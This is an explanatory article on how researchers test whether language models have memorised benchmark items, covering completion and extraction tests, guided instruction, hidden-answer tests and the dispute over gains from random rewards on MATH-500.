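# Recall-based and perturbation-based tests for memorisation in language models

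## What does it mean for a language model to have memorised a test item?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Its developers first fit it to a very large body of text, called the training data. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are public, and their questions often end up in the training data. A model may therefore answer a question correctly because it can solve it or because it reproduces an answer from its training data. People who can query a model but cannot inspect its training data use memorisation tests to distinguish between these explanations.

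One problem in MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems, asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make $2^{24}$ a perfect nth power. The correct answer, which *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives, is 7, because n must divide 24 and 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. A model that replies "7" may have counted the divisors. It may also have had the problem and its solution in its training data, and the reply would look the same.

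Anyone can search the training data of a few models for test items. The developers of OLMo 2 published its training data, and Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, searched it for a 15-word passage from the middle of each MATH-500 problem. The search found the passage for 183 of the 346 problems long enough to contain one. Most leading models can't be checked this way. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, looked at the ten models at the top of a public leaderboard and found that none had disclosed its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly rating of developers' openness, still lists training data among the subjects on which companies are most opaque, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

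### How a model produces text

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Under greedy decoding the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Under sampling it draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities before the draw. The program raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a higher temperature makes them more even. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 gives about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 gives about 0.67 and 0.33. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

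Temperature matters a good deal for memorised text, since sampling one wrong token can stop the model from reproducing a passage it would otherwise have completed. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test problems and solutions of MATH, the larger benchmark from which MATH-500 comes. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on ten copies or fewer, and cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

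The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because this product becomes tiny for long texts, researchers usually report the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities. If a model gives the three tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the phrase has probability 0.0625 and its loss is (0.69 + 0.69 + 1.39) / 3, or about 0.92. If each token had probability 0.9, the loss would be about 0.11. A low loss means that the model gives the text's tokens high probabilities on average. This may be because the text was in the training data, or because it resembles what people commonly write.

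### Four conditions that can come apart

An item is a member of a training set if it was in the training data and a non-member if it was not. Fu and colleagues define membership with a function that equals 1 when the training data contain some text that counts as the same as the item, and they let the researcher decide whether only identical strings count or paraphrases do too. Contamination is the presence of test items, or near-copies of them, in the training data. A trained model has memorised an item if its behaviour on the item depends on that item, or a near-copy, having been in the training data. A benchmark score is inflated if it is higher than it would have been without the contamination.

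It is tempting to treat these as one thing. None of them guarantees the next.

An encyclopaedia article in the training data is a member, but it contaminates a benchmark only if a test item repeats its text. The practice problems that accompany the MATH test set are also members of many models' training data, and training on them is legitimate.

Less obviously, contamination can occur without lasting memorisation, as Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*. They inserted benchmark questions, some of them 144 times, into an early stretch of the training of a small model with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), then continued training on fresh text. Shortly after the insertions, the model did better on the inserted questions than on comparable ones held back. The advantage had gone after roughly 12 billion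 further tokens, five times the amount that a standard rule of thumb prescribes for a model of that size. When the copies were instead spread over the whole of a shorter training run, a model with 1.6 billion parameters correctly answered 52% of the held-back questions, 68% of those inserted four times, and 95% of those inserted 144 times.

A model can also memorise an item and gain little or nothing from it on the test. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, trained BERT, a model that fills in hidden words, on Wikipedia text mixed with 100 copies of labelled film reviews. In one case the model filled in the hidden label correctly 15 percentage points more often for reviews it had seen than for unseen ones. After they fine-tuned the model (trained it further to rate reviews), its advantage on the seen reviews was under one point. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern.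 In almost all their models, training on a single copy of the test set pushed the loss on it below the level that their fitted curves give for unlimited training on clean data. Yet models trained on ten copies or fewer solved hardly more problems than uncontaminated ones.

Memorisation can even lower a score. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted questions from WinoGrande, a benchmark of sentences with a blank to fill, into the training data in multiple-choice form. They then tested the model on the same questions in fill-in form, and accuracy fell as the number of inserted copies rose.

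A model can score highly without having memorised any test items. Fu and colleagues use the term "task contamination" for cases where the training data contained other examples of the same task, which can raise performance on items the model has never encountered. The resulting score is misleading if the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles an unfamiliar kind of task, but not if it is meant to measure competence at the task.

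### The counterfactual definition

The word "depends" in the definition of memorisation carries a comparison with something that did not happen: how the same model would have behaved had the item been missing. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, made that comparison exact. Let A be a training procedure, D a collection of texts, and M(f, x) a measure of how well a model f performs on item x. Then

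$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S'), x)]$$

where S and S′ are random subsets of D. The first term is the average performance on x of models whose training data included x. The second is the average for models whose training data did not.

For the problem about $2^{24}$, M could be 1 if the model answers 7 and 0 otherwise. Suppose 90% of the models trained with the problem answer it correctly. If 80% of the models trained without it also do, the score is 0.1 and nearly all of the success comes from ability. If only 10% do, the score is 0.8, even though the models trained with the problem would look equally good on the benchmark in both cases.

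Averages are needed because training involves chance, such as the order of the data, and the resulting random differences between two models are much larger than the effect of a single text. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 400 small models on each of three text collections. Each model saw a random quarter of the documents, so any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. They measured the share of tokens each model predicted correctly. An old news report typed in capitals scored 0.65. An automatically generated notice about stock options, one of many that differ only in the company and the figures, scored 0.04.

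That second result makes the definition hard to apply to benchmarks. Removing one copy of a text changes little if near-copies remain. Zhang and colleagues wanted this, because they were looking for rare texts that models had memorised. But a maths problem posted on fifty websites would score near zero for the same reason, even if the model reproduced it exactly. For test items, x has to stand for the problem and all its near-copies, and the comparison models must have seen none of them.

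With that amendment, the definition is the right ideal, but it is impractical for any large model. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open model of that name, puts the main training run for 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens at around 6 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), excluding failures and downtime. The developers estimate that, with overheads, training such a model takes about 90 days on 4,096 processors. Four hundred such runs would take almost a century on those processors. Leaving out one item at a time takes no less computation. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, had to retrain a small model 50 times to score 50 passages, and they propose a substitute, prior-aware memorisation, that needs no retraining. Outsiders also lack the training data they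 would need to retrain the model.

Researchers can partly get around this problem by planting test items in the training data. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same text, but added extra passages and test questions to the training data of one model in each pair. They chose at random which items to insert and how many times, from once to 256 times. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a way to run many insertion experiments within one training run. Such experiments measure the average effect of contamination on groups of items. They cannot show whether a particular commercial model memorised a particular problem, but they do provide items known to be in or absent from the training data, which researchers can use to check the tests meant to detect such memorisation.

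### Recall tests and perturbation tests

A recall test checks whether the model can regenerate an item's text or answer from a prompt that should not be enough to produce it. Testers commonly give the model the first part of the item, called the prefix, and have it supply the remainder. Cutting the example after about 60% of its words leaves the prefix "For how many positive integers n > 1 is it true". If the model continues with "that $2^{24}$ is a perfect nth power?", memorisation is a natural explanation, since nothing in the prefix points to $2^{24}$. A correct completion is weak evidence of memorisation if a capable model could have guessed the remainder.

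In a perturbation test, the tester alters the input and infers memorisation from how much the model's output, score or accuracy changes. An answer-preserving edit might reword the example but keep its numbers. An answer-changing edit might replace $2^{24}$ with $2^{36}$, which makes 8 the correct answer. If the model still replies "7", that is some evidence that it is answering from memory. Methods differ on whether a larger or a smaller change suggests memorisation.

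Which tests an outsider can run depends on their access to the model and its training data. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) distinguishes black-box methods, which use only the model's output; grey-box methods, which use partial information such as token probabilities; and white-box methods, which use the model's internals or its training data. Text output is enough to compare a completion with the true remainder of the item, or to count correct answers before and after an edit. Tests based on loss need token probabilities, which also make recall tests more informative. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that greedy decoding gives each continuation a probability of either 1 or 0, whereas the underlying token probabilities show how close the model came to producing it.

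The white-box category combines access to a model's weights (its parameters) with access to its training data. Many developers release the weights but not the training data. Someone with the weights can compute the loss of any text, feed in a bare prefix without the formatting of a chat service, or train the model further, and still not know whether the item was in the training data.

### Scoring a test

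Suppose the model continues the prefix above with "that $3^{24}$ is a perfect nth power?". Exact match gives this a score of 0, because it counts only completions that reproduce the true remainder word for word. ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here six of the seven words agree and the texts are equally long, so the score is 6/7, or 0.86. Anand's audit flags scores of 0.75 or more, so it would treat this completion as recalled, although the model has written a different problem. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, which here is 1, counted in words. Cooper and colleagues, who count in tokens, allow a distance of up to 5 when they measure near-verbatim reproduction of 50-token passages.

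These scores describe single completions. Judging the test itself requires items known to be in or out of the model's training data. The test's false-positive rate is the share of non-members, items outside the training data, that it flags as memorised. Anand ran the 0.75 rule on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, which appeared too late for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to have trained on them. With 60% prefixes, the rule flagged four of the 60 (6.7%). Exact match flagged none. Such a rate applies to another benchmark only if the non-members are matched controls, texts the model cannot have seen that resemble the tested items in source, style and length.

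A false-positive rate describes a test at one threshold, while AUROC summarises its performance across all thresholds. AUROC is the probability that the test scores a random member above a random non-member, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Suppose two members score 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-members score 0.6 and 0.2. The member scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 75%. But any threshold low enough to flag the member at 0.4 also flags the non-member at 0.6, which makes the false-positive rate at least 50%.

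## How does a test based on completing a text work?

Researchers have built several versions of the recall test in which a model completes a benchmark item from its prefix. The versions differ in where they cut the item, how they present the prefix, and how many matches they require to classify a benchmark as contaminated.

### The procedure, step by step

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on the MATH-500 problem about $2^{24}$. They gave models only the first 40% of the problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", which could begin a great many questions. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, continued with "it true that $2^{24}$ is a perfect nth power?", which matches the rest of the problem word for word. It then worked through a solution and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta,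 turned the same prefix into a garbled question about divisors, made up five answer options and chose 16.

A tester who wants to judge a whole benchmark first has to choose which items to test. Wu and colleagues tested all 500 problems, while other researchers have used only ten. A small sample can easily miss partial recall. If a model can complete 5% of a benchmark's items, a random sample of ten will include none of those items about 60% of the time.

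Testers next choose where to cut the text, either after a fixed share of the words or after a fixed number of tokens. A longer prefix provides more cues for recall, but it leaves a shorter remainder, which a capable model can sometimes predict exactly without having memorised it.

The tester then feeds the prefix to the model as raw text, without the chat template (the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply). The template tends to make the model respond to the text instead of continuing it, which can hide much of what the model has memorised. Wu and colleagues also gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the continuation contained the correct answer. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a variant specialised in mathematics, the rate was 53.6% without the template and 20.2% with it.

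Most testers decode greedily so that anyone can repeat the result. The model usually keeps writing after the question ends, as Qwen2.5-7B did, so the tester cannot compare the whole output with the remainder. Anand lets the model write 256 tokens and counts an exact match if the continuation begins with the true remainder. Anand trims the continuation to the remainder's length before computing ROUGE-L.

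Exact match gives a yes or no for each item. ROUGE-L and probability scores need a threshold, which researchers have often picked by judgement. Cooper and colleagues break every such procedure into a model, a decoding rule, a rule for choosing prompts, a score, and a rule for deciding when the score is high enough. They argue that earlier work left the last rule unspecified, and that the threshold should be set by running the same procedure on matched controls, which shows how often non-members reach a given score.

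Finally, the tester uses the flags on individual items to judge the benchmark as a whole. The tester can report the share of items completed and compare it with the share for another model or a newer benchmark, or can apply a rule fixed in advance, such as one exact match in ten items. Neither method measures how much of the benchmark was in the training data, because models memorise only some of what they train on.

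### Discoverable extraction and its probabilistic form

The fixed-length version of the test comes from research on how much of its training data a model can leak. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain some k-token string p followed directly by s, and the model produces s from p under greedy decoding. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. In the experiments, s was always 50 tokens long, or about 25 words. Later researchers commonly pair a 50-token s with a 50-token prefix and call the method discoverable extraction.

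Carlini and colleagues could check the first condition because they studied the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on a public text collection called the Pile. Someone testing for contamination usually cannot check it, and so needs to estimate how often a model would complete a text it had not seen. Carlini and colleagues estimated this with GPT-2, an older family of models trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

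The largest GPT-Neo model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of the passages from a 50-token prefix and 65% from a 450-token prefix. A model that fails on a short prefix may therefore still have memorised the passage. These percentages are not rates for the training data as a whole, because the sample deliberately over-represented text that occurs many times in the Pile.

Greedy decoding also misses some memorised text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, another model trained on the Pile. The true token was the model's first choice for each of the first 36 tokens of a 50-token remainder, but its second choice for the 37th. Greedy decoding took the first choice there and never returned to the passage, although every later true token would have been the first choice if the 37th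 had been correct. Discoverable extraction counts this as a failure, but sampling from the model's 40 most probable tokens at each step had a 16.2% chance of producing the entire remainder.

Hayes and colleagues therefore score the passage by that chance. If the prefix is the first a tokens of a text z and the remainder is the next k, the probability of the remainder is

$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+k} P(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

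Without sampling any outputs, the tester can calculate the probability that the model will produce the remainder. A single pass of the full text through the model gives the probability of each true token after the true tokens before it, and the tester multiplies these probabilities for the remainder. With plain sampling at temperature 1, the result equals $e^{-kL}$, where k is the number of tokens in the remainder and L is the average loss per token, so the score carries the same information as the loss.

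The chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p_z)^n$. If $p_z$ is 16.2%, a user would need about six attempts on average to succeed, and 17 for a 95% chance of success. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula on 250 passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the results agreed.

The score is small even for text the model predicts very well. A model that gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90% produces the whole remainder about 0.5% of the time. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) counted a 50-token remainder as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, an average of about 87% per token. They moved a 100-token window through each of 200 books in steps of ten characters because they did not know where the training examples began. Most of the 14 models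 they tested had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel so well that it generated a near-perfect copy of the whole book from the first few words.

### Guided instruction

Probabilistic extraction does not work on a chat service that returns only text. Plain completion is also harder there, because developers train chat models to follow instructions, and a model given half a sentence may reply to it instead of continuing it. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, explicitly ask the model to complete the text. In their guided instruction, they name the dataset and the split (training, validation or test), supply the first part of an item, and ask the model to finish it exactly as it appears in the dataset. In their general instruction, they ask for a completion without naming the source.

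One example comes from WNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. The first part describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends "It waited at the top." The prompt included this text and the label, which was that the second sentence follows. With the guided instruction, GPT-4 wrote "The cat waited at the top", which exactly matched the second sentence in the dataset. With the general instruction, it wrote a longer sentence about the cat being up the tree after the chase.

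Golchin and Surdeanu drew ten items from each split and tried two ways of deciding whether the split was contaminated. The first scores the completions from both instructions by ROUGE-L or by BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity in meaning, and flags the split if the guided completions score significantly higher in a bootstrap test. This test redraws ten items from the original ten many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average gap in scores each time. If the gap nearly always favours the guided instruction, chance is an unlikely explanation. The second uses only the guided completions. GPT-4, given a few examples of human judgements, compares each completion with the original, and the split counts as contaminated if GPT-4 finds at least one exact match or two near-exact ones.

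The two prompts in the bootstrap comparison differ only in the dataset's name, but an improvement could still have a cause other than contamination. The name can also cue the dataset's format, which a model may know from descriptions or from other items. In the WNLI example, a model may know that the second sentence usually restates part of the first with the pronoun replaced. It then needs only to replace "It" with "The cat", and the label confirms that choice.

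Golchin and Surdeanu tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two splits of each of seven datasets, for 28 scenarios in total. They report that the GPT-4 judge was 92% to 100% accurate, measured against the verdict of two human experts who read the completions and applied the same rule of one exact or two near-exact matches. This accuracy measures how well GPT-4 reproduced human judgements of the completions. It could not measure how often the verdicts were right about the training data, because OpenAI had not released that data.

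For GPT-3.5, the GPT-4 judge agreed with the humans on 13 of the 14 splits, but the humans flagged only one split and the judge flagged none, so a judge that never flagged anything would have done equally well. The judge's agreement with the humans on all 14 splits for GPT-4 is more informative, since the humans flagged seven of them. The bootstrap test with ROUGE-L was less consistent, agreeing with the humans on 13 splits for GPT-4 and seven for GPT-3.5.

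Two smaller checks did involve known training data. In the first, Golchin and Surdeanu deliberately contaminated GPT-3.5 by training it further on items from three datasets whose training splits the human judges had found clean for that model. It then reproduced at least one item exactly from each dataset. Before this training, it had completed one item about Jupiter's moons with a long paraphrase, and afterwards it gave the true remainder, "Jupiter has twelve moons." In the second, they tested GPT-4 on the training split of GSM8k, a set of school maths problems that OpenAI had said was partly in GPT-4's training data, and found at least two near-exact matches.

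Both checks show that the method can detect existing contamination, but they don't measure how often it raises false alarms. The deliberate contamination was also easy to detect, because the added text included the dataset's name and split, which the guided instruction also supplies, and the model was tested right after training.

### Partial-prompt completion of maths problems

Wu and colleagues dropped the instruction and returned to raw text. They cut each problem after 40%, 60% or 80% of its length and decoded greedily. Alongside older benchmarks they used the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, a set of 100 problems that appeared after the Qwen2.5 models. These are the percentages of problems that each model completed exactly, as Wu and colleagues report them:

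| Model | MATH-500, 40% shown | 60% shown | 80% shown | LiveMathBench, 40% shown | 60% shown | 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.2 | 54.6 | 65.8 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 21.2 | 40.2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6 | 3.8 | 17.8 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The table holds two comparisons, and each addresses a weakness of the other. Llama 3.1 8B had the same MATH-500 prefixes as the Qwen models but completed only 3.8% of the problems at 60%, which suggests that the remainders are not easy to guess. Llama is weaker at mathematics, however, and a stronger model might be better at guessing how a problem continues. If that explained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's completions on MATH-500, the model should also have completed some LiveMathBench problems at 60%, but it completed none.

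This could still happen to some extent if the benchmarks differ in style or in the length of their remainders. A benchmark's age alone does not determine how often a model can complete its problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4% of those in MinervaMath, an older set. According to Anand, the MinervaMath remainders are typically twice as long as those in MATH-500, but a difference in length is unlikely to explain the 54.6% completion rate on MATH-500. Across seven models, Anand found no exact matches on the recent AIME problems used as controls, whether the models saw the first 40% or 60% of the text, and considers Wu and colleagues' result at 60% consistent with that.

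The average ROUGE-L scores are much less informative without a baseline, because different maths questions share many words. On LiveMathBench at 60%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 0.33 and Llama 0.32, although neither model completed any problem exactly.

The pattern continued in Qwen3, Alibaba's next generation of models. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the base versions (the models before training as assistants) completed 21.8% of the problems with 4 billion parameters, 32.0% with 8 billion and 43.6% with 14 billion. After further training, the 14-billion model completed only 7.4%, so testing only the version that most people use would have suggested far less memorisation.

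### Why random rewards made the result matter

Wu and colleagues wanted to explain an odd finding about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way of training models to solve problems. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the solutions with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. In 2025, Shao and colleagues assigned the 1s and 0s at random instead. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in such rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

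A coin toss carries no information about mathematics, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B would not have needed any if it had memorised much of MATH-500. The training might just have made it produce answers it had already memorised. This mattered well beyond one experiment, because researchers were using the same models and benchmarks to show that new training methods worked. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model used a Qwen model, and they write that contamination threatens every result obtained with Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500.

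Wu and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent improvement comes from the model getting used to the chat template. They found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 50.6% of MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it, a gap of 21.6 points, which is about as large as the gain from random rewards.

To separate memory from ability, Wu and colleagues needed problems that no model could have seen. They wrote a generator, RandomCalculation, that combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into random arithmetic expressions of one to 20 steps. If mathematical strength lets Qwen profit from random rewards, they argued, it should profit here too. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and held back 300, once with five-step and once with ten-step expressions. Since the answers often run to many decimals and the model would rarely hit one exactly,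 the correct reward gave partial credit. For a model's answer a and a true answer b it was, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right)$$

so an answer of 10.1 where 10 is correct earns 0.945.

The model improved steadily with correct rewards and outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced small gains at most, which faded as the expressions grew from five steps to ten. Inverted rewards, which favoured wrong answers, quickly ruined performance.

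Wu and colleagues conclude that this rules out mathematical strength as the explanation. The experiment supports them, but RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. It consists of long decimal arithmetic with no words to interpret, and the model was much less sure of its answers to it before training. Random rewards might help only where a model is already usually right, whatever the reason. New word problems that the model could solve about 70% of the time would have been a closer comparison.

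### Later evidence on the contamination explanation

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the partial-prompt test before and after training with spurious rewards, which are unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. They examined problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B got wrong before this training but solved afterwards. The model's completions of these problems improved on MATH-500 but not discernibly on LiveMathBench. The researchers also tracked perplexity, the exponential of the loss. When the reward favoured wrong answers, the Qwen model's perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text of problem and answer rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose. The researchers could also strengthen or weaken the Qwen model's performance on the contaminated benchmark by rescaling certain units in its middle layers.

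These results fit the idea that the training brings out stored answers. But Yan and colleagues treated every problem that went from wrong to right as leaked, and used those problems to locate the mechanism. They would therefore also have counted a problem as leaked if the model had only learned to answer it in the proper format. This makes the contrast with LiveMathBench and with the other models stronger evidence than the location of the units.

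Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) present the main challenge in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They argue that contamination cannot be what makes random rewards work, even if Qwen-Math is contaminated, because models outside the Qwen-Math family also improve. With random rewards, a Llama model that had already trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved on MATH-500 about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did. In one run, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the training broke down. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, showed no comparable gain. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much. They propose that whether a model benefits depends on how strong it is relative to the training problems.

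The small Qwen model is good evidence that contamination is not sufficient for a gain. The Llama result does not show that contamination is unnecessary, because Chen and colleagues describe both the model's base and its teacher as contaminated with MATH-500. However, Wu and colleagues' completion test had found little sign of this in the base, Llama 3.1 8B.

Their mathematical account also has a gap. If $n_c$ of a group of G solutions are correct, true rewards give the correct solutions a push of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, and random rewards on average give them none. With 16 solutions, the average loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The account helps to explain why strong models train more smoothly with random rewards, but not why they improve.

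Chen and colleagues cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who instead attribute the reported gains to details of the training algorithm and the evaluation, and found that random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the competing studies used different prompts, models and training settings. The dispute is about how the memorised problems affected training, and it does not change the completion rates on MATH-500.

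## How can a test ask for an answer the prompt does not determine?

A tester can withhold something that a solver would need and ask for the answer anyway. The first 40% of the problem about $2^{24}$ ends before that number appears, so nobody could work out the answer, 7, from it. A model that replies "7" has either recalled the problem or been lucky. This kind of test can catch a model that remembers the answer and little else, which a completion test would miss because it catches only models that reproduce an item's wording.

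The reasoning fails if the model can infer the answer from what remains in the prompt. Since some answers are nearly always inferable, the tester needs to know how often an equally able model that had never encountered the items would succeed. Call this rate g. Suppose a model remembers a share m of the items and always gets those right, and succeeds on the others at the rate g. Its overall success rate o is then m + (1 − m)g, which gives

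$$m = \frac{o-g}{1-g}$$

Let g be the share of items a model gets right among those it doesn't remember. A model that gets 50% of all the items right remembers about 47% of all the items if g is 5%, but only 17% if g is 40%. Testers rarely know g, and each test design gives a capable model different ways to answer correctly without remembering.

### Answering part of a maths problem

Wu and colleagues ran a test of this kind by giving models part of a problem and checking whether the continuation contained the correct answer. They call the success rate partial-prompt answer accuracy. With 60% of each MATH-500 problem shown, this accuracy was 53.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B.

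The Llama figure is less informative than it looks, because the model answered only 1.6% of the problems correctly even when given their full text in the same raw-text form. It would have scored close to zero on partial problems however much it had memorised. The version of Llama trained to follow instructions is a fairer comparison. It answered 43.6% of the problems correctly when given the full text, 15.0% when given the first 60% and 7.4% when given the first 40%. Memorisation and guessing may each explain part of the 15%. A capable model can often predict roughly how a problem will continue, and even a wrong prediction can lead to the right number, because many of the answers are small whole numbers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such accidental matches can occur, since they check only the final answer.

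New problems give an estimate of g, provided they are about as hard for the model as the old ones. LiveMathBench problems are too hard for this, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered only 7% of them from the whole text and 2% from 60% of it. The 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions make a better comparison. The model solved four of the 30 problems from 2024 when given the full text, and four when given only the first 40%. The 2025 problems appeared after the model's release. It solved five of those 30 from the full text, one from the first 80%, and none from the first 60%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a lucky guess is unlikely. Sixty problems are too few to support a firm conclusion, but a larger set of this kind would be the right control.

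### Guessing a hidden answer option

A multiple-choice question has one correct answer and, in principle, countless wrong ones. In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) therefore hid one of the wrong options and asked the model to supply it, given the question, the correct answer and the remaining wrong options. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, GPT-4 reproduced the hidden option exactly in 57% of cases, ChatGPT in 52%, Mistral 7B in 1% and Llama 2 13B in 0%.

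In one of the successes, ChatGPT may not have needed memory to supply the hidden option, "Drug traffickers". The question was which option is not a nonstate actor that threatens the United States, and the correct answer is China. Every wrong option therefore has to be a nonstate actor that does threaten the United States, and drug traffickers are among the first that come to mind, although Deng and colleagues argue that the list of possible wrong options is very long.

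Deng and colleagues tried to remove questions in which some options reveal another. They dropped questions with yes-or-no options, true-or-false options or mathematical symbols, and questions in which any two options had a ROUGE-L score above 0.65. The ROUGE-L filter detects shared words, so it can miss options that form a series without sharing any. For example, "spring", "summer" and "autumn" together imply "winter".

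The low scores of the open models don't show that g is low. Deng and colleagues report that most of the other open models they tried gave the correct answer whatever the wording of the instruction, so a low score may mean only that a model misunderstood the task. The similar scores of GPT-4 and ChatGPT are better evidence for memory, since a much stronger model should have been clearly better at inferring the missing option. Both models also scored 12% or less on five other benchmarks, although the options there are of different kinds. After Deng and colleagues trained ChatGPT further on the MMLU test set, it guessed nearly every missing option. To measure false alarms as well, testers would need new questions by writers who follow the MMLU format, with one option hidden in the same way.

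They also tried hiding an important word of the question, as in "Where did [...] cookies originate?", where the missing word is "fortune". On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4 supplied the word in 17% of cases, and in 29% when the prompt included the web address of the question's source. Many of those sources are Wikipedia articles, whose addresses contain their titles, so the address may have revealed the missing word.

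### Naming the file to be changed

Programming benchmarks suit this kind of test well because a normal task includes a lot of information that a tester can withhold. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model normally receives an issue (a user's report of a fault or a missing feature) and the project's code (the repository). It must then write a change to the code (a patch) that passes tests it does not see.

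Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, withheld the repository. They gave ten models only the issue and the project's name, and asked for the path of a file that needed changing. An answer counted as correct if the actual fix had changed that file. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score on SWE-bench Verified. These are the percentages of issues for which it named a correct file:

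| Source of the issues | All issues | Issues without file paths or import statements |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76 | 70 |
| The rest of SWE-bench (sample) | 69 | 63 |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 59 | 50 |
| Seven other popular projects | 55 | 47 |

Even the bottom row is high, so g is large. Some of those issues may also have been in o3's training data, but naming conventions and general knowledge of a project must explain a good deal. For example, an issue about scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, contains code that imports `linear_model` and calls `RidgeClassifierCV`. Anyone who knows the library can tell roughly where to look. The research group Epoch AI points out that SWE-bench Verified mainly tests simple bug fixes in a few well-known repositories. A model may know such a repository without having memorised any of the tasks.

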